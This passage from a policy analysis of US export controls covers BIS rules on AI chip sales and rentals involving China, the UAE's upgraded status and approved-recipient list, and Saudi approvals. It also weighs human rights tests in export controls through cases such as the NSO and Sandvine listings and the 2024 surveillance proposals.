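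Lenders have reacted before BIS has ruled on any of this. Banks are reconsidering a $1.2 billion loan for the Pecém project, although construction continues, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. Veja, also citing Bloomberg, reported that banks had stopped arranging a $480 million loan for Singapore's Aolani Cloud to buy Nvidia processors for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. Representatives of five lenders discussed pulling out for fear of breaking the new rules. In these cases the rule restricted ByteDance's access to chips even though officials had not refused any licenses. It may also deter projects that BIS would have approved.

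### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to do all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the EAR, gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was none of these. BIS had also pushed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access to chips, which suggests that it did not think it already had that power. Congress has not passed the act.

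BIS has a better argument when chips move. The EAR have long required licenses based on what a buyer will do with an item, and a license for chips going to a particular kind of data center fits that pattern. The argument is weaker when an operator keeps its chips in place and takes on a new customer, because BIS has to call the change a "transfer" to bring it under the rules, even though the chips have not crossed a border or changed owners.

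BIS's reading of the 2023 control is also disputed. BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that restricted companies receive or use directly as the end user, and urged companies that had violated it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "significant but contestable". A Malaysian operator that rented most of its data center to a Chinese company in 2025 might have relied on BIS's own advice that computing services were outside the EAR. It must now either report a violation it may not have committed or hope that BIS does not pursue the matter.

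BIS had signaled some of this in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies abroad, which a spokesperson described as clarifying requirements in place since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). That guidance was about companies acquiring the chips, while most of the new dispute is over companies that never acquired them.

### Licenses for chips sold to China

While BIS was preparing to restrict chip exports to China's neighbors and chip rentals by Chinese companies, it was licensing direct sales to China. Since January 2026, officials had reviewed applications for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips case by case instead of presuming denial, subject to the conditions described earlier. Washington raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at about the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). More powerful chips,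 including Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, still faced a presumption of denial.

The change made applying worthwhile, though it did not guarantee approval. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell about 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The figures come from documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released, as reported in dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and some companies that the US Defense Department has designated as Chinese Military Companies.

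Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. If most of the 879,000 approved chips were H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, Washington approved more computing power than that for China in about six months. Critics can reasonably ask why a Brazilian university should need a license for 50 chips because they might end up in China, when Alibaba can get a license to buy thousands directly.

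Far fewer chips seem to have been delivered than approved. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of revenue in one quarter from licensed sales to China, equivalent to about 96,000 chips at the $25,000 per H100 that CSIS assumed. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The 96,000 estimate excludes sales by AMD, the other main US supplier, and any licensed sales Nvidia made in other quarters, so the true total could be considerably higher.

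Selling an older chip with conditions attached is also different from losing track of a newer one. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, the type of chip that Gigabyte traced to Shanghai. Unlike a smuggler's customer, a licensed buyer has to name its remote users and describe its security, and the US government knows where the chips are supposed to be. But most of the conditions are promises by the applicant, and American inspectors have little chance of checking them inside China. Selling to companies on the Defense Department's own list also undermines the claim that the controls exist to slow China's military.

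Nvidia and AMD responded to the committee's figures by saying they comply with US export rules. Nvidia added that several government agencies took part in the licensing and imposed strict conditions. dpa-AFX reported that the Commerce Department had not replied. The closest thing to an official explanation is Trump's remark that Lutnick had wanted to avoid damaging relations with China, a diplomatic reason rather than a security one.

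The current review policies can produce odd results. Officials would review an application from Alibaba for H200s case by case, as they would one from a Malaysian hospital. They would also review case by case an application to let Alibaba rent 800 Blackwell chips in a large Finnish data center, but an application to sell it the same chips would face a presumption of denial. BIS's reading of the 2023 control implies that if Alibaba rented most of a smaller data center, officials would treat the rental like a sale and apply the same presumption, even if fewer chips were involved. BIS has not explained how it will decide applications under the data center control, so suppliers cannot yet tell whether most rentals will go ahead or stop under case-by-case review.

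## Easier chip access for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

BIS relaxed its terms for the United Arab Emirates, the main target of its 2007 Group C proposal, four months before it tightened them for Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. Saudi Arabia has also won approval for large chip purchases, but exporters still need a license to supply it. Human rights groups accuse both governments of spying on critics and imprisoning dissidents.

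### From the 2023 license requirement to the first approvals

Under the October 2023 chip rule, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, which was then in Group D:4. Officials approved licenses for ordinary buyers by default, but the process could take months. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that successive administrations feared the most advanced technology could leak to China through the UAE.

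Much of the worry was about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), and promised to divest from Huawei. The Biden administration licensed G42 to buy Nvidia chips. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

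When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for technology cooperation. It included a 1-gigawatt AI data center, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt site, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. If that figure is right, one year's imports could be ten times the number of H100s the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country over three years.

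Approvals came slowly. In October 2025 the Commerce Department cleared exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return. G42 was approved on November 19, the same day as Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. By the conversion CSIS used for the Diffusion Rule, that is about 132,000 H100s per company, more than two and a half times the rule's cap for a middle-tier country.

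The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The first chips under the May 2025 agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, according to the country's ambassador in Washington.

### How the July 2026 rule works

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026, and the UAE fought alongside them. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. After the war began, Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly for better export terms. They cited India, which gained trade benefits after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE received the same title in September 2024.

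On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, the group of trusted partners. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the international export-control arrangements. India is an imperfect precedent because it had joined three of the four arrangements before BIS put it in A:5.

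The UAE's move from Country Group D:4 to A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips sent there. BIS kept the requirement by adding the UAE to it by name, so the UAE is now the only A:5 country where a chip's destination alone can trigger the need for a license. No license is needed if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally takes delivery) and every end user are on a list of approved recipients.

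The list also controls access to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). Under STA, exporters can send many military, space and dual-use items without individual licenses if they meet conditions on certification and record-keeping. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, sets out who gets what:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other items under STA |
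|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | No |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License; BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | No |
| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations and government contractors | License | No |

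The July rule did not set a review policy for the last group. At the time, the regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's presumption of approval up to the national cap, which BIS was not enforcing. Since November, officials have presumed approval of most applications for the UAE, so an unlisted buyer must still apply but is unlikely to be refused.

Suppose the UAE's interior ministry wants 2,000 H100s. The supplier needs no license to deliver them to the ministry's own data center or to Core42, because both the ministry and Core42 are approved. The supplier does need a license if a private contractor takes delivery and runs the machines for the ministry, because contractors are not on the approved list.

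BIS did not explain whether a customer who rents chips over a network counts as an end user under the July rule. The question matters because G42's earlier licenses were disputed partly over the risk that it would serve Chinese customers. Approval does not override the end-user and end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai still cannot receive chips without a license. The November rule closed part of the remaining gap by requiring G42's suppliers to get a license if G42 rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, even though G42 is on the list.

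### What G42 must do by April 2027

BIS gave G42 and Core42 license-free access for 270 days. In the introduction to the rule, it wrote that both must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean registering a company in Delaware, moving the headquarters, or selling most of the shares to Americans. According to a Hindustan Times article, people familiar with the discussions said G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners.

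US authorities could more easily reach the assets and executives of a company that had really moved, whereas a new registration with the same chairman and data centers would change little about who decides how the chips are used.

The binding text is also stricter than the introduction. It makes the authorization expire automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention becoming a US company, so G42 could meet that condition and still need BIS to act. Expiry would stop new license-free purchases, but G42 has nine months to buy chips before then and would keep them.

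Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS promised to consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record. It has not explained what an application should contain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*.

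The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review license applications, have no formal role in these decisions. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration over companies such as G42.

### BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the upgrade mainly by the UAE's value as a partner. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's part in the 2026 war. It also called the country the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Semafor describes a sum of that size as a pledge, and NDTV Profit puts the pledge at $1.4 trillion. BIS added in a press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI projects at home with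 investment in American ones.

Washington's main complaint about the UAE in 2007 was that goods were reaching Iran. Fighting Iran gives the UAE a reason to stop them, but it matters less for whether AI chips reach China. Investment matters for that only because a country with large assets in the United States has more to lose from a dispute.

Only one of BIS's reasons directly concerns diversion. BIS called the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and wrote that an American export control officer there works closely with local authorities. It gave no figures for seizures, prosecutions or failed inspections. The officer's presence is weak evidence of low risk, since the Commerce Department has long posted such officers to hubs it is worried about. Greenberg Traurig, which advises companies on using the new terms, still warns of "significant risks related to export controls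 and sanctions evasion in the UAE".

The UAE's controls have improved a great deal since 2007, but the war and the investment commitments better explain why the upgrade came in July 2026. Better controls alone also would not explain why Singapore, whose law the UAE had copied, faced new restrictions four months later.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, suspects a financial motive. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family, for a 49% stake. MGX then used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren wants Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the rule. The White House denies any conflict of interest.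 The payments do not prove that money bought the rule, and the UAE's military help could plausibly explain it on its own. But the payments make it harder to trust a system in which political appointees choose the recipients.

BIS classified the rule as not significant and expected about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving exporters $950 in paperwork. Industry analysts thought the greater access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

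### Surveillance, dissidents and Sudan

The rule does not mention human rights or surveillance. The press release refers to the UAE's commitment to preventing "diversion and misuse", but BIS did not define misuse or describe what the UAE had promised.

The case of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner, is some evidence of how the UAE might use powerful computers. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect his phone with the Israeli spyware Pegasus, and its researchers thought the UAE government was the likely operator. In 2018 a court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

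Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the devices of activists, journalists and foreign officials, in an operation called Project Raven. In 2021, three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges that included supplying hacking services without an export license while working for a UAE company. Prosecutors had therefore already treated the UAE's surveillance as an export control matter.

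The New York Times reported in December 2019 that US officials regarded ToTok, a popular messaging app, as a spying tool for the UAE government. Other reporters traced the app's ownership to G42. ToTok's founders denied that it was used for spying. Of these cases, this one is the most relevant to the list because it links G42, which has license-free access, to alleged state surveillance.

In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of government critics, many of whom had already served long terms. Human rights groups called the trial unfair. The authorities said the defendants had set up a secret terrorist organization and had received their full legal rights.

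Critics also cite the UAE's alleged role in Sudan's civil war. In January 2024 a UN panel of experts described as credible the allegations that the UAE was sending weapons through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. A year later the US government concluded that the group had committed genocide. The UAE denies arming either side and says its flights carried aid. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the facts. This is the most serious of the allegations, and although it concerns weapons rather than chips, it raises the question of whether the UAE can be trusted not to pass sensitive goods to others.

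None of these cases involved American AI chips, and several predate G42's purchases, so they are evidence of the UAE's intentions more than of what it has done with the chips. Those intentions matter because AI models can sort through intercepted messages and camera footage far faster than human analysts.

The UAE and G42 have answered concerns about China in much more detail. G42 describes its security as "gold-standard" and says it can give "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". Its data centers in the UAE contain only Western hardware, to avoid Chinese back doors, and it keeps the AI machines physically separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras. According to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025), it also has a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which follows BIS guidelines. The UAE's ambassador,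 Yousef Al Otaiba, attributed the 2025 approval to the US and UAE governments' confidence in each other. G42's measures can keep out thieves and unauthorized customers, but they do not restrict what G42 does for its own government.

The July rule also made it easier to supply the UAE's security services with other equipment. Exporters can ordinarily use license exceptions to send "crime control" items, which include much police equipment, only to a few allies and for narrow official or personal purposes, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. UAE agencies can now receive many of these items under license exception STA. Another exception lets exporters send certain cybersecurity items to UAE government users, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Exporters still need a license for equipment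 designed mainly for secretly intercepting communications, which neither exception covers.

### Saudi Arabia's approvals

Saudi Arabia has obtained chips without the UAE's new status. It remains in D:4, so its suppliers must apply for licenses. In November 2025, Humain was approved for the same amount of computing power as G42. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but security hawks in the Trump administration still raised concerns that both countries' ties to Beijing could lead to chips or AI systems helping China's military.

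Saudi Arabia's rights record is at least as bad as the UAE's. In October 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the country's consulate in Istanbul. US intelligence agencies concluded in a report released in 2021 that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The Saudi government rejected the report, and the crown prince denies ordering the killing. In 2022 a jury in California convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent. He had looked up private information about the government's critics. That case is closer to the risk from AI chips because it involved an effort to identify people from their data.

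Neither episode prevented the Humain approval, which the Commerce Department announced the week the crown prince visited Washington. The conditions described in published accounts concern security, reporting and China. Still, a license requirement lets officials add terms to the next purchase or refuse it, an option they have given up for the UAE's listed recipients.

### Trusting recipients instead of countries

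A list lets BIS separate Microsoft from a trading company registered last month in a Dubai free zone. The alternative was to treat the whole UAE as one risk, as BIS had in 2007 and as it would treat Brazil that November. The list also removes the advantage that new companies had in Malaysia before November 2026, because a new company in the UAE is not on the list when it is founded and its supplier has to apply for a license.

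The approach also puts large numbers of chips in a few known places. Inspectors can count machines at G42's main data centers more easily than at dozens of small importers, and G42 would risk its partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI if it were caught sending chips to China.

But a list's usefulness depends on how well officials vet the companies on it. An official with 30 days to decide might well have approved Megaspeed, or the Bangkok firm that Bloomberg named in the Super Micro case.

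BIS also does not have to review each order from a UAE recipient once it is on the list. Such a review might catch a buyer asking for more servers than it could use, as the Super Micro buyer allegedly did. The July rule did not limit quantities or require monthly reports to BIS like those for American-owned sites in the five countries. The framework and earlier licenses may impose some of these duties, but BIS did not make them conditions of staying on the list or explain what would get a recipient removed.

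BIS could fix these enforcement weaknesses with reports and inspections. Misuse is harder for the list to prevent, because the recipient itself may be the abuser. BIS vetted companies by name but approved the UAE's government agencies as a group, so the state security service gets the same access to chips as the health ministry.

Keeping the license requirement for government agencies would not necessarily have prevented abuse. Officials already presumed approval for most buyers, and the review policy for chip licenses in the eCFR does not mention human rights, although the policy for firearms and military items does. But US officials would at least have learned from a license application which agency wanted the chips, how many and why. They could then have approved a hospital system and questioned a project for monitoring social media.

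BIS could get some of that protection within the list by approving agencies one by one and making access conditional on how they use the chips. The human rights conditions in the validated end-user program for data centers were a partial model for this. The November 2026 rule abolished that program, according to Holland & Knight, and kept the UAE's list.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers similar terms to other Gulf states. If the rule were copied unchanged for Saudi Arabia, the kingdom's security services could buy advanced AI chips without a license.

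## Human rights tests in US export controls

US officials can refuse an export license because the buyer might use the goods for repression. This test first covered police equipment, and in 2020 BIS extended it to almost everything that needs a license. BIS has also put police forces and surveillance companies on the Entity List. But officials apply the test only to sales that need a license, so when BIS let the UAE's security services receive AI chips without one in July 2026, it also exempted those sales from human rights review.

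### Police equipment

To promote human rights abroad, the EAR require licenses for "crime control" items, mostly equipment for police and prisons. The table lists the main items from the Code of Federal Regulations section *Crime control and detection*.

| Items | Where exporters need a license |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint and voice-identification equipment, lie detectors, police infrared viewers, water cannons, shotguns with barrels under 24 inches | Most countries outside NATO |
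| Handcuffs, leg irons, stun guns | Every country except Canada |
| Equipment designed for executions | Every country |
| Implements of torture | Every country |

The first row exempts NATO members and certain other military allies, regardless of their human rights records. A supplier can send fingerprint equipment to the police in Turkey, a NATO member that has jailed many journalists, without a license, but needs one for Uruguay.

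The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has separate export licensing policies for torture implements and ordinary police equipment. Officials generally refuse applications for torture implements. They generally look favorably on applications for police equipment, case by case, unless there is civil disorder in the country or region or a risk that someone will use the items to violate or abuse human rights. BIS adopted the human rights risk test in October 2020, replacing one that required evidence that the importing government might have violated internationally recognized human rights, according to the Federal Register's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020).

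The new wording lets officials consider abusers outside government, such as a private prison company or a militia, and they no longer need evidence of past violations. But the test also depends on the particular goods, so a government with a terrible record might now get favorable treatment for equipment it is unlikely to misuse.

On the same day, BIS added water cannons to the list because of a gap in an earlier law. In November 2019, Congress had barred officials from licensing exports of certain crowd-control equipment, including water cannons, to the Hong Kong Police Force. But exporters did not need a license to send water cannons to Hong Kong at the time, so the law did not block those exports.

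### Extending the review beyond police equipment

Under the October 2020 rule, officials also apply the rights test to items that need a license for other reasons, such as national security, except items controlled to prevent shortages at home. BIS aimed the change particularly at telecommunications, information security and sensor equipment. For example, if network equipment needs a license because it has military uses, officials can refuse a license to sell it to a state telephone operator that would use it to read dissidents' messages.

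The extension covers only items that the recipient could use "specifically to violate or abuse human rights", and the regulation does not define "specifically".

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists protecting human rights among the foreign policy purposes of export controls. In December 2022 Congress also gave BIS power to control Americans' work for particular foreign security and intelligence services, even if they export nothing. This power could cover work like the hacking that former US intelligence staff did for the UAE.

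### Police and companies in Xinjiang

BIS can use the Entity List to restrict exports to a single police bureau or company without restricting exports to its whole country. A committee of officials from several departments can add an entity by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. By July 2024, BIS had listed 103 entities on human rights grounds.

In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organizations over the surveillance and mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies, and the other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii. Suppliers needed a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and officials reviewed applications for most items with a presumption of denial.

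The EAR give several aims for crime controls, including deterring abuses and distancing the United States from them. The Xinjiang listings did more to distance the United States from abuses than to deter them. American companies could no longer supply the listed organizations without permission, but the police could still buy Chinese cameras and software. Hikvision's revenue rose in each of the next four years, and there is little sign that the listings reduced surveillance in the region.

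In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security had to justify Entity List additions on the basis of general US foreign policy interests. In March 2023 it amended the Export Administration Regulations to make "protecting human rights worldwide" an explicit ground for listing, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023).

### NSO Group

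In November 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four companies to the Entity List, including NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, and Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker. BIS's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cited evidence that the two Israeli companies had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy staff. Officials apply a presumption of denial to license applications to supply any of the four companies, according to BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

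The listing restricts what NSO can buy, but it does not let the United States block sales of Pegasus to Saudi Arabia or Morocco. Israel's Defense Ministry approves NSO's contracts. The listing worked mainly by making NSO harder to supply and riskier to do business with.

NSO's chief executive testified that the company lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, according to a Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2025). Some of the damage had causes other than US export controls. In 2022 the White House warned against a possible purchase of NSO's technology by the US defense contractor L3Harris, and the talks failed. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using spyware that foreign governments had used against US personnel or dissidents. WhatsApp was also suing NSO for hacking WhatsApp users.

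NSO's co-founder Omri Lavie has played down the listing and said the company could still do business in the United States, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group allegedly pushes for comeback under Trump administration*. But the company has spent nearly $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, and getting off the list is thought to be its main goal, according to an NPR report in Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). Candiru, now called Saito Tech, also hired a Washington law firm to seek its own removal from the list, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*.

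It is harder to judge whether the listing reduced abuse. In 2025 a federal judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users and fined it $4.4 million. WhatsApp later accused NSO of breaking the order, but the judge ruled in October 2026 that WhatsApp had not provided enough evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The ruling does not show that NSO had stopped. The listing did not shrink the overall market either, since British cyber officials estimated in 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware or similar intrusion tools.

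NSO would have to convince the Commerce, State, Energy and Defense departments that the abuses had ended and that it no longer posed a significant risk to get off the list. Matthew Borman, who handled export control policy at BIS for more than 20 years, told the Post that a foreign policy reason could also be enough. If the administration wanted to accommodate Israel, he said, all four departments would presumably agree.

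In May 2025 the White House canceled a meeting with NSO, and officials said they had no plans to remove it from the Entity List. Later that year the company announced that American investors had bought it and appointed David Friedman, a former Trump ambassador to Israel, as chairman. NSO was still listed in May 2026. By then the Treasury had lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator, a rival spyware, and US immigration authorities had acknowledged approving their own agents' use of spyware.

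### Sandvine

Sandvine, a company based in Canada, sells equipment that telecom operators use to identify and manage internet traffic. BIS listed it in February 2024 because customers had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship, and to target activists, including with spyware. BIS removed it eight months later.

By then Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). It had also changed its leadership, set up an ethics committee and promised to spend some of its profits on protecting rights. Sandvine (2024) announced that it would sell its technology only in democracies.

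Of the listings described here, Sandvine's most clearly changed a company's conduct, probably partly because Sandvine had a large lawful business to protect. Telecom operators in democracies also need to manage traffic. NSO, which sells spyware to governments, would lose a larger share of its business by giving up its more repressive customers.

The digital rights group Access Now welcomed Sandvine's reforms but warned against removing companies too early, writing in *Proceed with caution* (2024) that it was not yet clear whether the commitments would last. The Commerce and State departments said they would monitor Sandvine, but they no longer have a license requirement to use as leverage, and restoring one would take a new vote. Governments that lost Sandvine as a supplier could also turn to its competitors.

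Selling only to democracies does not rule out abuse. In 2025 independent researchers found that someone had used Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli-founded company Paragon, against journalists and activists in Italy.

Listings also depend on politics. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. BIS made no additions or removals in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It listed Megaspeed that November because of chip diversion.

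### The 2024 proposals on police and facial recognition

Listing abusers one at a time is slow, and a police ministry can have thousands of local offices. In July 2024 BIS proposed covering whole security services at once by requiring a license to send any item on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalog of controlled goods, to a "foreign-security end user" in certain countries. The list includes many ordinary computers, so a supplier would have needed a license to send laptops to a police station in Zimbabwe.

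The Bureau of Industry and Security defined these end users as bodies with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", from national ministries down to city police. The definition also covered anyone else performing such functions, including private prisons, forensic laboratories, labor camps and some data centers. It left out civilian fire, ambulance and rescue services.

The rule would have applied to the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, such as Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, China, Iraq, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. BIS also named Group E, but the countries in that group were already under arms embargoes.

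An arms embargo is a better sign of repression than a missile concern or a busy port, but still a rough one. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were outside the group of embargoed countries despite their human rights records, while Cyprus was in it. The group also changes for diplomatic reasons. Cambodia left it in February 2026, after the State Department lifted its arms embargo on the country, so the rule would no longer have covered Cambodia's police.

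Officials would have reviewed each application for an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse and presumed denial if they found one. A separate provision would have required Americans to get a license before supporting security bodies that BIS had specially marked on the Entity List.

BIS also proposed controls on facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, including the software that matches faces. It would have classed them as crime control items, so exporters would have needed a license for most countries outside NATO. The proposal exempted systems that only check whether a person may unlock a phone, car or building.

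In 2020 BIS asked the public about surveillance controls and received 22 comments. Half favored controls on particular users and uses over controls on particular goods. Exporters argued that the same product may have many uses, citing facial recognition in cars and airports. They also argued that broad lists would hold back innovation and that lists quickly go out of date. Other commenters wrote that some governments used the technology to track people and link their movements to their fingerprint, iris and DNA records.

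The proposals combined the two approaches. The police rule covered a wide range of goods in a few countries, and the facial recognition rule covered a narrow range of goods in most of the world.

BIS expected fewer than 200 license applications a year from the changes. The law firm Akin warned in *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed* that these and related proposals would require "dramatic expansions" of compliance programs. Both could be right, because most of the work would be in checking customers. A company selling computers to a Chinese distributor would have to find out whether any were going to a police bureau or a contractor that ran a detention center, even if it never applied for a license.

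The proposals drew 17 comments by the September 2024 deadline, but BIS did not adopt them before the Biden administration left office. As of July 13, 2026, the overview of Part 744 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control Policy* listed no control on foreign-security end users. BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposals or issued a final rule.

### The voluntary code of conduct

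US controls on surveillance tools do little if buyers can get the same tools from Europe, Israel or Japan. In March 2023 the United States and a group of other governments issued a code of conduct on export controls and human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) names 23 partners:

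- in Europe, Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Kosovo, Latvia, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Slovakia, Spain and the United Kingdom
- elsewhere, Australia, Canada, Ecuador, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Linked with Human Rights Concerns in New Initiative* also includes Costa Rica in its list. Israel, where NSO and Candiru are based, is on neither list.

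The *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, published in full by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), commits governments to "make efforts to ensure" that their laws can control exports to likely abusers. They also agree to share information about risks, seek assurances from buyers and meet regularly. The code does not name any goods or countries that need stricter treatment. BIS called it "voluntary, nonbinding", and governments that ignore it face no penalty. The EU had already made its own surveillance controls binding on member states.

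The code's weakness made it easier to sign, and its commitments on sharing information could still help. A US license refusal is more useful if German officials know about it before the buyer approaches a German supplier.

Governments have taken the same voluntary approach to spyware through the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France lead. Participants issued a code for governments in 2025 and guidelines for companies in November 2026, which the United States joined. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise companies to assess risks, comply with export controls and monitor who can use their tools. Access Now and other campaigners had wanted more, including mandatory switches that would let a supplier disable its product. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, thought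 the negotiations had improved the balance between security and human rights, but noted that nobody has a clear way to track what governments have done to carry out their promises.

### Do these rules fit AI chips?

When BIS proposed the facial recognition controls, it argued that AI had made repression less labor-intensive, because tracking people had once taken thousands of hours of manual work. The proposed controls covered cameras, databases and software, but not the AI chips that do the calculations for facial recognition systems.

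The 2020 extension of the rights test applies to advanced AI chips when an exporter needs a license for them. It is the main basis for considering human rights in chip license applications, since the chip rules' own review policies do not mention human rights.

The test is fairly easy to apply to police equipment. A water cannon has few uses apart from controlling crowds, so officials mainly need to know who will use it and against whom. But the same H100 chip can analyze medical scans or search camera footage for a protester. If "specifically" means that repression must be the item's main use, the test would almost never apply to chips. If it only means that a buyer could use the chips for repression, officials would have to consider the test for nearly every government purchase.

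Chip quantity is also a poor indicator of misuse. If a system describes each face with 512 numbers, comparing one face with a police database of 100 million takes about 51 billion multiplications and as many additions, or roughly 100 billion operations. An H100 can in theory perform 2,000 trillion operations a second, enough for 20,000 such searches. Even at 1% of that speed, it could run 200 searches a second. Finding faces in live video takes more computing power, but a police force would still need far fewer chips than a company training a leading AI model. Thresholds such as 12 million TPP are meant to limit large AI projects and would not stop this kind of surveillance.

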